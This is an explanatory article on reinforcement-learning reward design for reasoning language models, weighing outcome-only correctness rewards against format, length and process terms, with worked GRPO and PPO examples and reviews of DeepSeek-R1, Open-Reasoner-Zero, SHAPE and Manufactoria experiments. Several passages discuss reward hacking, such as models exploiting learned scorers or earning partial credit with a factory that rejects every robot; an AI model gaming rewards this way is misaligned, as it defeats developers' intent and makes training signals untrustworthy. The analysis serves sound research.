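# Whether outcome-only rewards make auxiliary shaping unnecessary in reasoning training

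## Outcome rewards, auxiliary terms and three meanings of "unnecessary"

Developers use reinforcement learning to improve large language models at mathematics, programming and other problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes a solution, a program scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that solutions like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The simplest score, called an outcome reward, depends only on the final result and is 1 if that result is correct and 0 if it is not. Many teams add auxiliary terms to the score for other features, such as a required layout, a suitable length or sound intermediate steps. Adding these terms to guide or speed up learning is usually called reward shaping.

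Researchers disagree about whether reasoning training needs extra reward terms. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a correct-or-not reward is enough and that anything more complicated may give the model something to exploit. *Physics-R1* (2026), on olympiad physics problems with images, also recommends a correct-or-not reward over one with five components. Other teams keep an extra term. *PrAg-PO* (2026), on mathematical reasoning, favours a simple format bonus but warns against elaborate formatting rules. *Think Twice* (2025), on training a model to judge other models' responses, keeps a format check. *OpenReward* (2025), where the judging model can also use tools to gather evidence, keeps a reward for tool use before the verdict.

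Practitioners are just as divided. Many groups have tried to reproduce DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists 15 of the resulting models. Five used a reward for accuracy alone, eight added a format term, and two added a length term.

DeepSeek's own account has caused some confusion about whether it used outcome-only rewards. The introduction to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the reward as based "solely" on correct final answers, but the section on reward design includes a format reward with the same weight as accuracy. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI agents, cites the model as a case where outcome-based rewards were sufficient. That is fair if the contrast is with costly step-by-step supervision, which DeepSeek did without, but not if "outcome" means only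 correctness.

### The training loop

Training starts with a question whose correct answer the developers already have. The model produces several complete responses, called rollouts, which differ because the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random. A verifier extracts the final answer from each rollout and checks it. For a mathematics problem, it might compare the boxed answer with the reference answer; for a programming problem, it can run the code against prepared tests. The reward function turns the result into a number, which the training algorithm uses to update the model. The process then repeats with new questions.

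Training uses a large number of rollouts. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first of its R1 models, for 10,400 steps, sampling 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions at every step. Hu and colleagues sampled 64 rollouts for each of 128 questions.

Pretraining on large amounts of text produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained to follow instructions. Developers often fine-tune the base model on worked examples before any reinforcement learning. Zero RL skips this stage and starts reinforcement learning from the base model. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. Hu and colleagues also used Zero RL, starting from the Qwen2.5 base models.

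Auxiliary terms matter a good deal in zero RL because the model has not been given supervised examples of a well-formed solution. As well as rewarding well-formed solutions, both teams asked for them in the prompt by telling the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another.

### From rewards to an update

A reward of 1 means little by itself, because on an easy question nearly every rollout earns it. Training algorithms therefore compare each reward with some expected level, and the difference is the advantage. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that Hu and colleagues used, gets the expected level from a second neural network that learns to predict rewards. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used, does without the second network and takes the average reward of all the rollouts for the same question. For a group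 of *G* rollouts with rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout *i* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards in the group spread.

Suppose two of four rollouts are right and two are wrong, with outcome rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) calculates the standard deviation this way, dividing the sum of squared distances from the mean by the number of rollouts, *G*. Software that divides by *G* − 1 instead gives advantages of about +0.87 and −0.87, which changes the size of the update but not its direction.

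GRPO then applies a rollout's advantage to every token in it. In the example, the update raises the probability of every token in the two correct rollouts and lowers the probability of every token in the two wrong ones, within limits on any single update. This is crude because it also reinforces harmless blunders in a correct rollout and discourages the good lines in a wrong rollout that went astray only in its last line.

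Since the formula compares rollouts only with others in the same group, adding the same amount to all four rewards would not change the advantages. An auxiliary term affects the update by giving a bonus to some rollouts and not others, which changes the advantages even when the answers stay the same.

### Format rewards, length terms and process rewards

A format reward is a separate bonus or penalty for following a required layout. DeepSeek rewarded its model for enclosing its reasoning in "think" tags. It wanted the tags to mark off the reasoning so that it would be easier to interpret and analyse, though they don't improve the mathematics.

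A length term depends on the number of tokens in the response. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, uses one to penalize responses that run too long. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this penalty as starting when a response passes a set threshold and growing with the excess. Developers can also tie a length term to correctness, so that only a correct answer can earn a bonus for brevity.

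A process reward scores the intermediate steps. It often comes from a process reward model, a second model trained on examples to tell good steps from bad ones. Suppose a five-step solution has an arithmetic slip in step four that makes the answer wrong. An outcome reward gives the whole response 0, while a process reward can credit steps one to three and mark down step four. GRPO's uniform advantage discards this information about individual steps. Step scores are hard to get, because someone has to label many steps by hand or find an automatic way to estimate which ones were sound.

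Most designs combine such terms with correctness by simple addition:

$$R = R_{\text{correct}} + \alpha R_{\text{format}} + \beta R_{\text{length}} + \gamma R_{\text{process}}$$

The Greek letters are weights that the developers choose, and a weight of zero removes a term. Few teams use all four terms. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), for example, sums correctness and format rewards where a rule can verify the answer, and applies a length penalty only on open-ended tasks, where no rule can.

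The weights determine how much correctness counts relative to format or brevity. With a weight of 0.1 on format, a wrong answer in the proper layout scores 0.1, while a right answer in the wrong layout scores 1. With a weight of 1, both score 1. Shen and colleagues warn that too large a weight can displace the main objective altogether.

### A format reward is not a format gate

A team can also require a format without giving a bonus for it by using a format gate, which gives badly formatted responses zero reward. The table compares this gate with a format bonus as large as the reward for correctness.

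| Response | Reward with a format bonus | Reward with a format gate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, required layout | 2 | 1 |
| Right answer, wrong layout | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, required layout | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, wrong layout | 0 | 0 |

The third row matters most for the dispute. With the bonus, but not with the gate, a model that cannot solve the problem can still raise its score by putting its tags in order. The second row shows that the gate can be harsh, because a model that solves the problem but gets the layout wrong receives the same 0 as one that does neither.

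Hu and colleagues correctly say that they use no format reward, but their reward function does have a format gate. It takes the answer only from between the answer tags, so a correct answer anywhere else earns 0. Some rule of this sort is hard to avoid when a program does the marking, because it has to find the answer before checking it. It still seems reasonable to call such a reward outcome-only, since layout alone never earns anything.

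Developers can also make other reward terms conditional. In *OpenReward*, the reward for using tools counts only when the final judgment is correct. This is meant to keep the model from earning reward for needless tool calls that lead to a wrong judgment.

### What "unnecessary" can mean

People who call an auxiliary term unnecessary may be making any of three claims, and the evidence bears on each of them differently.

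They may mean that **training without the term reaches the same final accuracy**. One good run without the term shows that it is not indispensable, at least for that base model, prompt and set of questions. Testing whether the term adds anything requires training both with and without it and holding everything else fixed. Comparing published models is not enough, because they also differ in base model, data and algorithm. In their survey of the reproductions, Zhang and colleagues remark that no rigorous experiment of this kind had established whether the format reward helped.

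They may mean that **training without the term reaches the same accuracy as quickly and as stably**. Final scores can't establish this, because a run could end at the same accuracy after twice the computation, or succeed only because the team restarted it after two collapses. Speed is much of the point of reward shaping, which Yang and colleagues define as changing the reward to accelerate learning, or to bias the model toward desired behaviour, without substantially altering the best policy (roughly, the way of responding that would earn the most reward). On that definition, a good shaping term may leave final accuracy about the same but help the model reach it sooner, so equal final accuracy is no argument against the term. The useful evidence is learning curves and the amount of computation used, preferably over repeated runs, since one stable run is little evidence of how often others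 fail.

Or they may mean that **nothing else of value is lost**. Users want correct responses, but they may also want readable ones, or want to avoid paying for thousands of superfluous tokens. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so for the later R1 model DeepSeek added a reward term equal to the proportion of words in the target language. DeepSeek reports that this slightly lowered performance, but it kept the term because people found the text more readable. Whether such a term is unnecessary depends on whether accuracy is the only goal, which benchmark scores cannot settle. Researchers have to measure the length or readability of the responses directly, and then decide how much accuracy they would give up to improve it.

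Opponents of auxiliary terms often argue that the terms are harmful as well as unnecessary, because each one gives the model another way to raise its reward without getting better at the task. Yang and colleagues argue that this is true of any added component, and that sparse rewards are harder to cheat because they offer fewer ways to do so. If they are right, a term that doesn't improve accuracy, speed or readability adds risk without benefit, and even a useful term has to help enough to justify the risk.

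## When a final-answer check gives a learning signal

A reward for correct answers alone is hard to cheat, but under GRPO it changes the model only when rollouts for the same question receive different rewards. If a question has 16 rollouts and all are wrong, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0. (The standard deviation is also 0, so training software usually adds a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The advantages are also 0 when all 16 are correct, because every reward equals the mean of 1. Some teams add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which can still change the weights but contains no information about the right answer.

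PPO has the same problem, but it arises differently. Its value network learns to predict a reward of 0 for questions the model always gets wrong, so an actual reward of 0 barely differs from the prediction and leaves the model almost nothing to learn from.

### How often every rollout fails

If the model solves a question with probability *p* on each independent rollout, all *n* rollouts fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The table gives this probability for groups of 16 and for the groups of 64 that Hu and colleagues used.

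| Success rate per rollout | All 16 fail | All 64 fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 98% | 94% |
| 0.01 | 85% | 53% |
| 0.1 | 19% | 0.1% |

Easy questions waste computation in the same way. At a success rate of 0.9, 19% of groups of 16 are entirely correct, and at 0.99, 85% are.

GRPO gives a rare success a lot of weight. One correct rollout among 16 gets an advantage of +3.87, while each of the 15 failures gets −0.26. On hard questions, though, the model may generate thousands of responses before one succeeds, and it learns nothing from them.

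*It’s Sparse Policy Selection, Not Capability Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Davis and Recht that popular algorithms with binary correctness rewards all in effect increase some function of the probability of a correct answer, and that this helps only when the base model already succeeds at a non-trivial rate. It also cites controlled experiments in which reinforcement learning produced real gains only on problems that were difficult for the model but still within its reach.

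### Getting mixed groups without changing the reward

One remedy is to start with easier questions. The model gets some of these right and some wrong from the start, and what it learns may raise its success rate on harder ones. Ring-Zero, a zero RL model, was trained on data introduced in stages, and its responses were allowed to grow longer as training went on.

Developers can also filter questions by pass rate. They run the model several times on each question and drop those it always solves or never solves. This saves computation, but it doesn't teach the model to solve the questions they dropped. They also have to repeat the filtering, because after a few hundred updates the model may be able to solve questions it couldn't solve at the start.

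A third option is to sample more rollouts. This works well at a success rate of 0.1 but badly at 0.001, where it takes 693 rollouts to have an even chance of at least one success. If the model has almost no chance of solving the question, no practical number of rollouts is enough.

### What a format bonus does to a group

When correctness produces no update, an auxiliary term still can, but that update is based only on what the term measures. Suppose a model gives four wrong answers, and one earns a bonus of 1 for using the required format. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correctly formatted answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58, so the update depends entirely on format.

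A smaller bonus does not change the advantages here. With a weight of 0.1, the rewards are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, so the distances from the mean and the standard deviation both shrink tenfold and their ratio stays the same. Developers may choose a small weight so that correctness counts for more than the bonus, but GRPO's normalization removes the effect of that weight on a question the model cannot solve. Only a variant that skips the division by the standard deviation would give a smaller update.

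This kind of update can still be useful. If the verifier looks for answers only between the answer tags, a model that learns to use the tags will have more of its correct answers counted, which can turn all-fail groups into mixed ones. The benefit ends once the model has learned the layout, because all four rollouts then earn the same bonus and the advantages return to 0.

The next table shows the advantages in a group that contains every combination of answer and layout.

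| Rollout | Correctness only | Format bonus of 1 | Format bonus of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, formatted | +1.00 | +1.41 | +1.09 |
| Correct, unformatted | +1.00 | 0 | +0.90 |
| Wrong, formatted | −1.00 | 0 | −0.90 |
| Wrong, unformatted | −1.00 | −1.41 | −1.09 |

With a bonus of 1, the middle two rollouts both have an advantage of zero, so the update no longer encourages the correct solution in the wrong layout or discourages the wrong solution in the right layout. A small weight helps in this group because it keeps the advantages close to those for correctness alone.

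### Potential-based shaping

Researchers worried about the side effects of extra rewards long before anyone trained language models this way. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one kind of extra reward cannot change which behaviour is best. It starts from a potential, a number $\Phi(s)$ that expresses how promising a state *s* is. In reasoning, a state is the question plus the text written so far. As Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, set it out, the bonus for moving from one state to the next is

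$$F(s_k, s_{k+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The theorem holds for any potential the designer picks. A poor choice may slow learning, but the best policy remains the best.

Without discounting, $\gamma$ is 1, and it is easy to see what happens to a whole response. Let $s_0$ be the bare question and $s_T$ the end of the response. Adding up the bonuses gives

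$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\left[\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\right] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The usual convention gives every finished response a potential of 0, which leaves a total of $-\Phi(s_0)$. That number depends only on the question, so every response to the question receives the same constant.

GRPO ignores constants of this kind, so potential-based shaping has no effect if a team adds the bonuses into one score per response and then computes GRPO advantages as usual. It cannot speed up learning or provide a learning signal for a group in which every answer is wrong.

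Potential-based shaping can help only if the algorithm gives credit to separate steps. If a model answers a question correctly a quarter of the time, the question's potential is 0.25. Each bonus is the change in potential from one step to the next, with the potential set to 0 at the end. In one rollout, the potential rises to 0.5 and then 0.75, but a slip in the third step lowers it to 0.1, and the final answer is wrong. The bonuses are +0.25, +0.25, −0.65 and −0.10. In a correct rollout, where the potential rises to 0.4, 0.8 and 1, they are +0.15, +0.40, +0.20 and −1.00. The last bonus cancels the outcome reward of 1, because success was already certain. Both sets add up to −0.25, so the totals don't distinguish the rollouts, but the −0.65 shows that the first rollout went wrong at its third step.

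The theorem does not cover a format bonus. Potential-based bonuses must add up to the same total for any two responses to the same question, but those responses can receive different format bonuses, and no later penalty cancels a format bonus.

Even without the guarantee, the best response is still a correct one, as long as the model can produce a correct answer in the required layout. Under a simple sum, that response earns both rewards and outscores everything else, whatever the weight. A conflict arises if the layout makes the reasoning worse. Say the model is right 60% of the time when it writes freely and 50% of the time when it follows the layout. With a layout bonus of 1, following the layout earns 1.5 on average against 0.6 for writing freely, so training favours the less accurate way of answering. With a bonus of 0.05, following the layout earns only 0.55, so training favours writing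 freely.

### Step-level credit against outcome-only training

Several recent methods avoid labelling steps by hand and estimate the step scores from final-answer checks.

Cui et al. (2025) introduced PRIME in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*. PRIME trains a second model only on whether finished answers are correct, uses it to derive a reward for each token, and keeps updating it during training. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME adds these token rewards to the outcome reward, compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group, and does not divide by the standard deviation.

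*Eurus 2 7B PRIME*, the team's page for the model trained with PRIME, reports that its average score over a set of benchmarks rose from 32.2 to 48.9. That 16.7-point gain is measured from the supervised model before any reinforcement learning, so it includes whatever a plain outcome reward would have achieved. The page also compares the model with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which scored 43.8 and used 32 samples for each of 66,000 questions. PRIME used four samples for each of 150,000 questions, less than a third as many samples in total. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the token rewards either, because the two models also had different supervised data.

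OREAL stays closer to outcome-only training. Lyu, Gao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Exploring the Limit of Outcome Reward for Learning Mathematical Reasoning* that, when rewards only mark responses as correct or incorrect, imitating the model's own correct responses is enough to learn the best policy that stays near the starting model. Learning from failures also requires a correction, because picking the best of several responses makes failures rarer than in ordinary sampling. If half of a model's answers are wrong, for example, the best of four is wrong only 6.25% of the time. OREAL therefore rescales the reward for failed responses. It also trains a token-level reward model from the outcomes to find which parts of a long solution mattered.

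With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 91.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Lyu and colleagues also applied it to a model of the same size that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and raised its score from 92.8% to 94.0%. These results show how far training can go when the only outside information is whether the answer is right. Like PRIME's results, they compare scores before and after training, so they don't show how much the token-level credit contributed.

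SHAPE offers a more direct comparison. It cuts each response into segments at points where the model was most uncertain about the next token. At each cut it makes the model stop and answer several times, with at most 16 tokens per answer, and takes the fraction of correct answers as the potential. A segment's advantage is then

$$A_k = R_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\left(\gamma_k\,\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\right)$$

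with $\alpha$ set to 0.3. Ai and colleagues compared SHAPE with outcome-only GRPO and with MRT, an earlier method that rewards progress from each segment to the final result. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with the average number of tokens per response in brackets.

| Starting model | GRPO | MRT | SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1% (6,111) | 51.9% (4,632) | 54.7% (4,165) |
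| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 55.6% (5,416) | 57.1% (4,238) | 59.4% (3,765) |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4% (9,650) | 74.2% (8,295) | 77.5% (7,404) |

SHAPE improved accuracy over GRPO by 2.6 to 3.8 points on all three models, while MRT improved it on only one. Step-level credit therefore does not always improve accuracy, though both methods shortened responses. Training SHAPE with eight segments per response took only 17% longer than with one.

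Potential-based shaping cannot explain all of SHAPE's improvement, because SHAPE departs from the theorem. Its discount $\gamma_k$ falls from 1 towards 0.9 as a segment gets longer, so two correct solutions can receive different total rewards. Ai and colleagues intended this because the original objective ignores response length. They prove that when $\alpha$ is below 0.5, a correct response still always receives more reward than a wrong one. SHAPE also gives extra weight to uncertain tokens within each segment. No variant in the ablation table keeps the discount at 1, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from knowing which steps helped.

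Methods like these help little on questions that the model never solves. If every forced answer is wrong, SHAPE's potential is 0 at every cut, so the bonuses are 0 too. PRIME's second model can apply what it learned from other questions, but its learned scores also give the model being trained something new to exploit.

### An outcome-only ablation that keeps a format reward

In *Stronger-MAS*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of removing dense rewards from a training run. They trained pairs of cooperating agents sharing one Qwen3-8B model. In the puzzles, one agent writes code to find a solution, and the other checks the result and chooses the moves. The dense rewards gave the agents substantial guidance. In Plan-Path, where the task is to find a route through a grid, the planning agent earned most of its individual reward for moves on a shortest path.

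| Task | Dense rewards | "Outcome-only" rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) | 96.0% | 93.0% |
| Sudoku (4 × 4) | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Plan-Path | 93.0% | 89.0% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that dense rewards speed up learning but aren't necessary for success. The final scores support only the claim that dense rewards aren't necessary.

The label "outcome-only" is also inaccurate. For this ablation, Zhao and colleagues removed the guidance about good moves, but the reward formula still gives each agent 1 for a validly formatted action, as much as the team earns for solving the puzzle. The experiment is good evidence that the agents could do without that guidance, but it did not test training without a format reward.

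Before training, the two-agent system could already solve some problems in all three games, including 71% of those in Plan-Path. Its baselines in the main results were 72% on Sudoku and 16% on Sokoban, but the ablation table seems to have swapped these two figures. If the main results are right, Sokoban was the hardest of the three, but even there a group of four independent attempts would include at least one success about half the time.

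### Partial credit as a warm-up

A task that the model never solves before training is a better test of whether auxiliary rewards can make a task learnable. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, built such a test from Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which players design factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They turned the game into a small programming language that no model could have seen before and generated new puzzles in it. In the puzzle family they studied most closely, the factory must accept robots whose tape contains a given pattern of colours.

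Sun and colleagues started with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which solved none of these puzzles even with 128 attempts at each. They trained it on 742 puzzles, with 48 puzzles per update and 16 rollouts per puzzle. GRPO made no progress when the reward was 1 for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise.

They next rewarded the fraction of tests passed. This is an auxiliary signal, because a program that passes seven out of ten tests is still wrong, but unlike a format reward, it measures performance on the task itself. The model improved for about 100 updates and then levelled off, with fewer than 0.01% of its programs passing every test. This is probably because a poor strategy can easily earn partial credit. For instance, a factory that rejects every robot passes every test in which rejection is the right answer.

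Training succeeded when it used partial credit as a warm-up and then switched to the all-tests reward. For about 450 updates after the switch, the success rate stayed below 1%. It then rose sharply, and the trained model eventually solved all the test puzzles within the number of attempts allowed. Sun and colleagues call this grokking, a term researchers originally used for networks that memorize their training examples and only much later begin to generalize.

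The arithmetic of all-fail groups helps explain the long plateau. Each update used 768 rollouts, so a success rate of 0.01% would yield about 35 correct programs over 450 updates, each with a large positive advantage. On this reading, the warm-up only had to get the model from practically never succeeding to succeeding occasionally, and the correct-or-not reward could train it from there.

Sun and colleagues also brought the model to near-complete mastery of the target family with a curriculum instead of a warm-up. They trained it on basic puzzles, then on an intermediate family about matching patterns in the tape, and finally on the target family. When the intermediate family required treating the colours as binary numbers, the model never got beyond low pass rates, although the two intermediate families were about equally hard. A curriculum can thus replace partial credit, but someone has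 to find an intermediate family that teaches the right skill.

The warm-up did not produce any complete solutions on a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, where the fraction of tests passed rose modestly and then stalled. But where the model already solved a few problems, a short warm-up made learning faster and smoother than starting with the all-tests reward, so partial credit can also help on tasks that a model would have learned anyway.

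### Discovery or sharpening

These results bear on a wider dispute about what a correct-or-not reward can teach. In a blog post, Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, ask whether it can give the base model new abilities or only "sharpens" it by making its existing good answers more frequent. Researchers often test this with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If training improves pass@1 but not pass@256, the model has become more reliable without solving new problems.

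Some evidence supports the sharpening view. Sun and colleagues cite work by Yue and others in which trained models beat their base models on a single attempt, but the base models matched or beat them when both had many attempts. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *The Invisible Leash?* that this kind of training may be limited to solutions the base model can already sample.

Setlur and Kumar think this is largely true under certain conditions, namely short response limits, narrow training data and binary rewards for correctness. They describe a "rich-gets-richer" effect, in which training makes a solution that happened to succeed more likely, so the model samples it more often and training reinforces it again. The model's solutions become less varied as a result. In their earlier experiments, training with an outcome reward rarely enabled a model to solve problems that the base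 model had failed to solve in a large number of attempts. Training with dense rewards for progress on individual steps enabled models to solve many problems that the starting model had failed to solve in 256 attempts.

Without dense rewards, an outcome reward can still train a model to produce long solutions that the base model would almost never have written. The base model may already be able to attempt a solution, check it and revise it, but it may seldom do all of this several times in one response. Longer chains of attempts and checks are more likely to end in a correct answer, so the outcome reward reinforces them, provided that the response limit leaves room.

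Suppose a problem requires four independent moves, and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will solve the problem once in 10,000 attempts on average, and only 0.16% of groups of 16 attempts will contain a success. If training on easier problems raises each move to 50%, the success rate becomes 6.25%, and 64% of groups will contain a success. A correct-or-not reward can then teach the model a solution it almost never found before, although it could already make each move some of the time.

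The Manufactoria result is hard to describe as mere sharpening, because the model went from no solutions in 128 attempts per puzzle to solving all of them. The base model may still have had some chance of success, since even 12,800 failures, from 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles, would be compatible with an average success rate of about 0.02%. But a solution that rare is of no practical use to someone who wants an answer, and GRPO could not find it without partial credit or a suitable curriculum. This case therefore shows that reinforcement learning can go beyond what the base model did in practice, but not that a correct-or-not reward can do so unaided from the start.

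In another experiment, Sun and colleagues used only the all-tests reward to train a model to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving or rotating containers. The base model could already solve some of the basic problems. After about 200 updates, the success rate on the training problems jumped to around 70%. The trained model also solved 60–70% of problems that required some combinations of skills it had only practised separately, such as simulating a container that both rotates and moves. The base model had solved almost none of these. On problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as finding starting conditions that make a ball's path repeat perfectly, the trained model's success rate stayed near zero.

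## Training runs that reward only correctness, and the format rules they keep

Most later zero RL projects copy DeepSeek-R1-Zero or react to it. DeepSeek trained it from its own base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with a reward that gave equal weight to a correct answer and the required tags. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024, 30 problems from a competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%.

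Layout affected the accuracy score as well. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the model had to put the answer to a mathematics problem in a set place, such as a box, so that a program could find it. The model therefore had to learn two layout rules, but only the tags around the reasoning earned a separate reward. DeepSeek limited its rules to layout because it wanted to see how the reasoning would develop if nobody steered its content. It also chose not to use neural networks to score reasoning tasks, because it had found that models learn to exploit such scorers in large training runs.

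R1-Zero became very good at competition mathematics without any reward for intermediate steps. DeepSeek used a format reward for the whole run, so the results don't show whether that reward helped.

### Open-Reasoner-Zero

Hu and colleagues, at StepFun and Tsinghua University, dropped the format reward and scored only correctness. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and also tried the method on models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters.

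They collected about 129,000 questions, mostly from public mathematics collections, and added program-generated reasoning tasks. They left out multiple-choice and proof problems, which their rule could not mark reliably, and removed questions that a language model solved too often or never. After 1,100 training steps, they selected about 13,000 questions that the 32B model had answered correctly in fewer than 4 of 64 attempts, and trained it on those for another 100 steps. The simple reward therefore depended on careful selection of the questions.

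The algorithm was a nearly plain version of PPO. Since the reward arrives only when the response is finished, PPO needs a way to pass it back to earlier tokens. Hu and colleagues chose settings under which the advantage of token *t*, before they rescaled it across the batch, is

$$A_t = R - V(s_t)$$

where *R* is the final reward and $V(s_t)$ is the value network's prediction from the question and the text so far. Every token thus feels the full effect of the final result. They also tried reducing one setting, $\lambda$, from 1 to 0.95. This makes the direct weight of the final reward shrink by 5% with each token of distance, so that only 0.6% of it is left 100 tokens back. In that run the reward rose slowly and fluctuated. With $\lambda$ at 1, it rose quickly and settled at about 0.8.

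The table compares the 32B model with one that DeepSeek trained from the same base model. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 48.1% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 92.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 55.5% |

This is closer to a tie than to the "superior performance" Hu and colleagues claim. Their lead is a third of a question on AIME, three questions on MATH-500 and about one on GPQA Diamond. A tie is still a good result for the simpler reward, but the comparison doesn't isolate the reward's effect, because the two teams also used different questions and algorithms.

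They also report needing only a tenth as many training steps as DeepSeek, but each of their steps used 8,192 responses, while R1-Zero's used 512. If DeepSeek also used 512 responses per step for its 32B model, its training run used fewer responses in total, even with ten times as many steps.

### The claim that complicated rewards invite hacking

Hu and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion than these scores can support. They write that preliminary experiments showed that complicated reward functions are unnecessary and "leave potential room for reward hacking". Elsewhere they call the simple rule "not only sufficient but optimal". But they give no numbers for those experiments and don't describe the rewards they tried or any hacking they saw. Their published ablations vary the PPO settings, the amount and language of the data, the batch size and the sampling, but none adds a format or length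 term.

The closest thing to a test of a more complicated reward is an experiment with KL terms, which penalize the model for drifting away from a reference model. The drift is measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how much two probability distributions differ. Developers can subtract the penalty from the reward or put it elsewhere in the training objective. Hu and colleagues tried both on the 7B model and got the most stable training and the best scores with neither. This is a reason to leave out the KL penalty, but it is little evidence for or against format bonuses, which reward something different.

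Zhang and colleagues' survey of R1 reproductions cites Open-Reasoner-Zero and one other paper for the warning that format rewards may encourage hacking. The warning may well be right, but Open-Reasoner-Zero offers no data for it. Its results support the more modest claim that a training run can succeed without a format bonus.

### How the model learned the tags without a bonus

Open-Reasoner-Zero still had a format requirement, and its prompt was a large part of why responses met it. The prompt describes the reasoning and answer tags, states that the answer must go inside the answer tags, and explains that a program will extract the final answer from a box. It ends with the opening reasoning tag, so the model's response starts inside the reasoning section.

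A gate can teach a layout because a correct answer gets no reward unless it follows the layout. Suppose the model is right with probability *p* whether or not it follows the layout. The table shows how much following the layout raises its average reward under a gate, a bonus of *w*, or both.

| Rule | Average reward in the layout | Average reward outside it | Gain from the layout |
|---|---|---|---|
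| Gate | *p* | 0 | *p* |
| Bonus, with the answer read anywhere | *p* + *w* | *p* | *w* |
| Gate and bonus | *p* + *w* | 0 | *p* + *w* |

Under a gate, the pressure to use the tags depends on how often the model is right. If it solves a question half the time, leaving out the tags lowers its average reward by 0.5. If it solves the question once in a thousand attempts, leaving them out lowers the average by only 0.001, so the model learns very little from the gate. A bonus for using the tags works equally well on both questions.

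A gate can also leave a hard question with no rewarded answers, even when some rollouts solve it. If a model solves a question 5% of the time and always uses the tags, a group of 64 rollouts has a 96% chance of including a rewarded answer. If it uses the tags only 10% of the time, the chance falls to 27%.

Hu and colleagues seem to have had neither problem. To their surprise, the base models already followed the layout with high probability under their prompt before this training, and rewarding correctness alone quickly increased compliance. They plot the increase but do not state the starting rate or the number of steps in the text. The plot supports their view that these models did not need a separate format reward. A model that rarely produced well-formatted or correct responses at the start would be a harder test.

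### Prompt templates can create the gap that training closes

The wording around a question can greatly change a base model's accuracy. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested two Qwen2.5-Math base models, before any reinforcement learning, with the R1 template, which asks for the tags; with Qwen's own mathematics template, which asks for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer; and with the question alone. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

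| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-Math template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| Question alone | 33.1% | 38.2% |

The larger model solved more than a third of the problems when given only the question and almost none when the question was in the R1 template. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pretraining text included questions joined directly to their answers, which would make a bare question the prompt most like its training data. Llama and DeepSeek models, however, were more likely to answer a question instead of continuing it when given the R1 template. DeepSeek-V3-Base was the least likely of the six models tested to answer a bare question, so DeepSeek had good reason to use a template for R1-Zero.

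Liu and colleagues then trained the 1.5B model with each of the three prompts on each of four question sets. They used Dr. GRPO, their version of GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation or the response length. With a suitable question set, the model reached about 40% accuracy with all three prompts. Accuracy rose by about 32 points with the R1 template but only about 7 with the bare question. Most of the larger gain therefore came from recovering ability that the template had suppressed.

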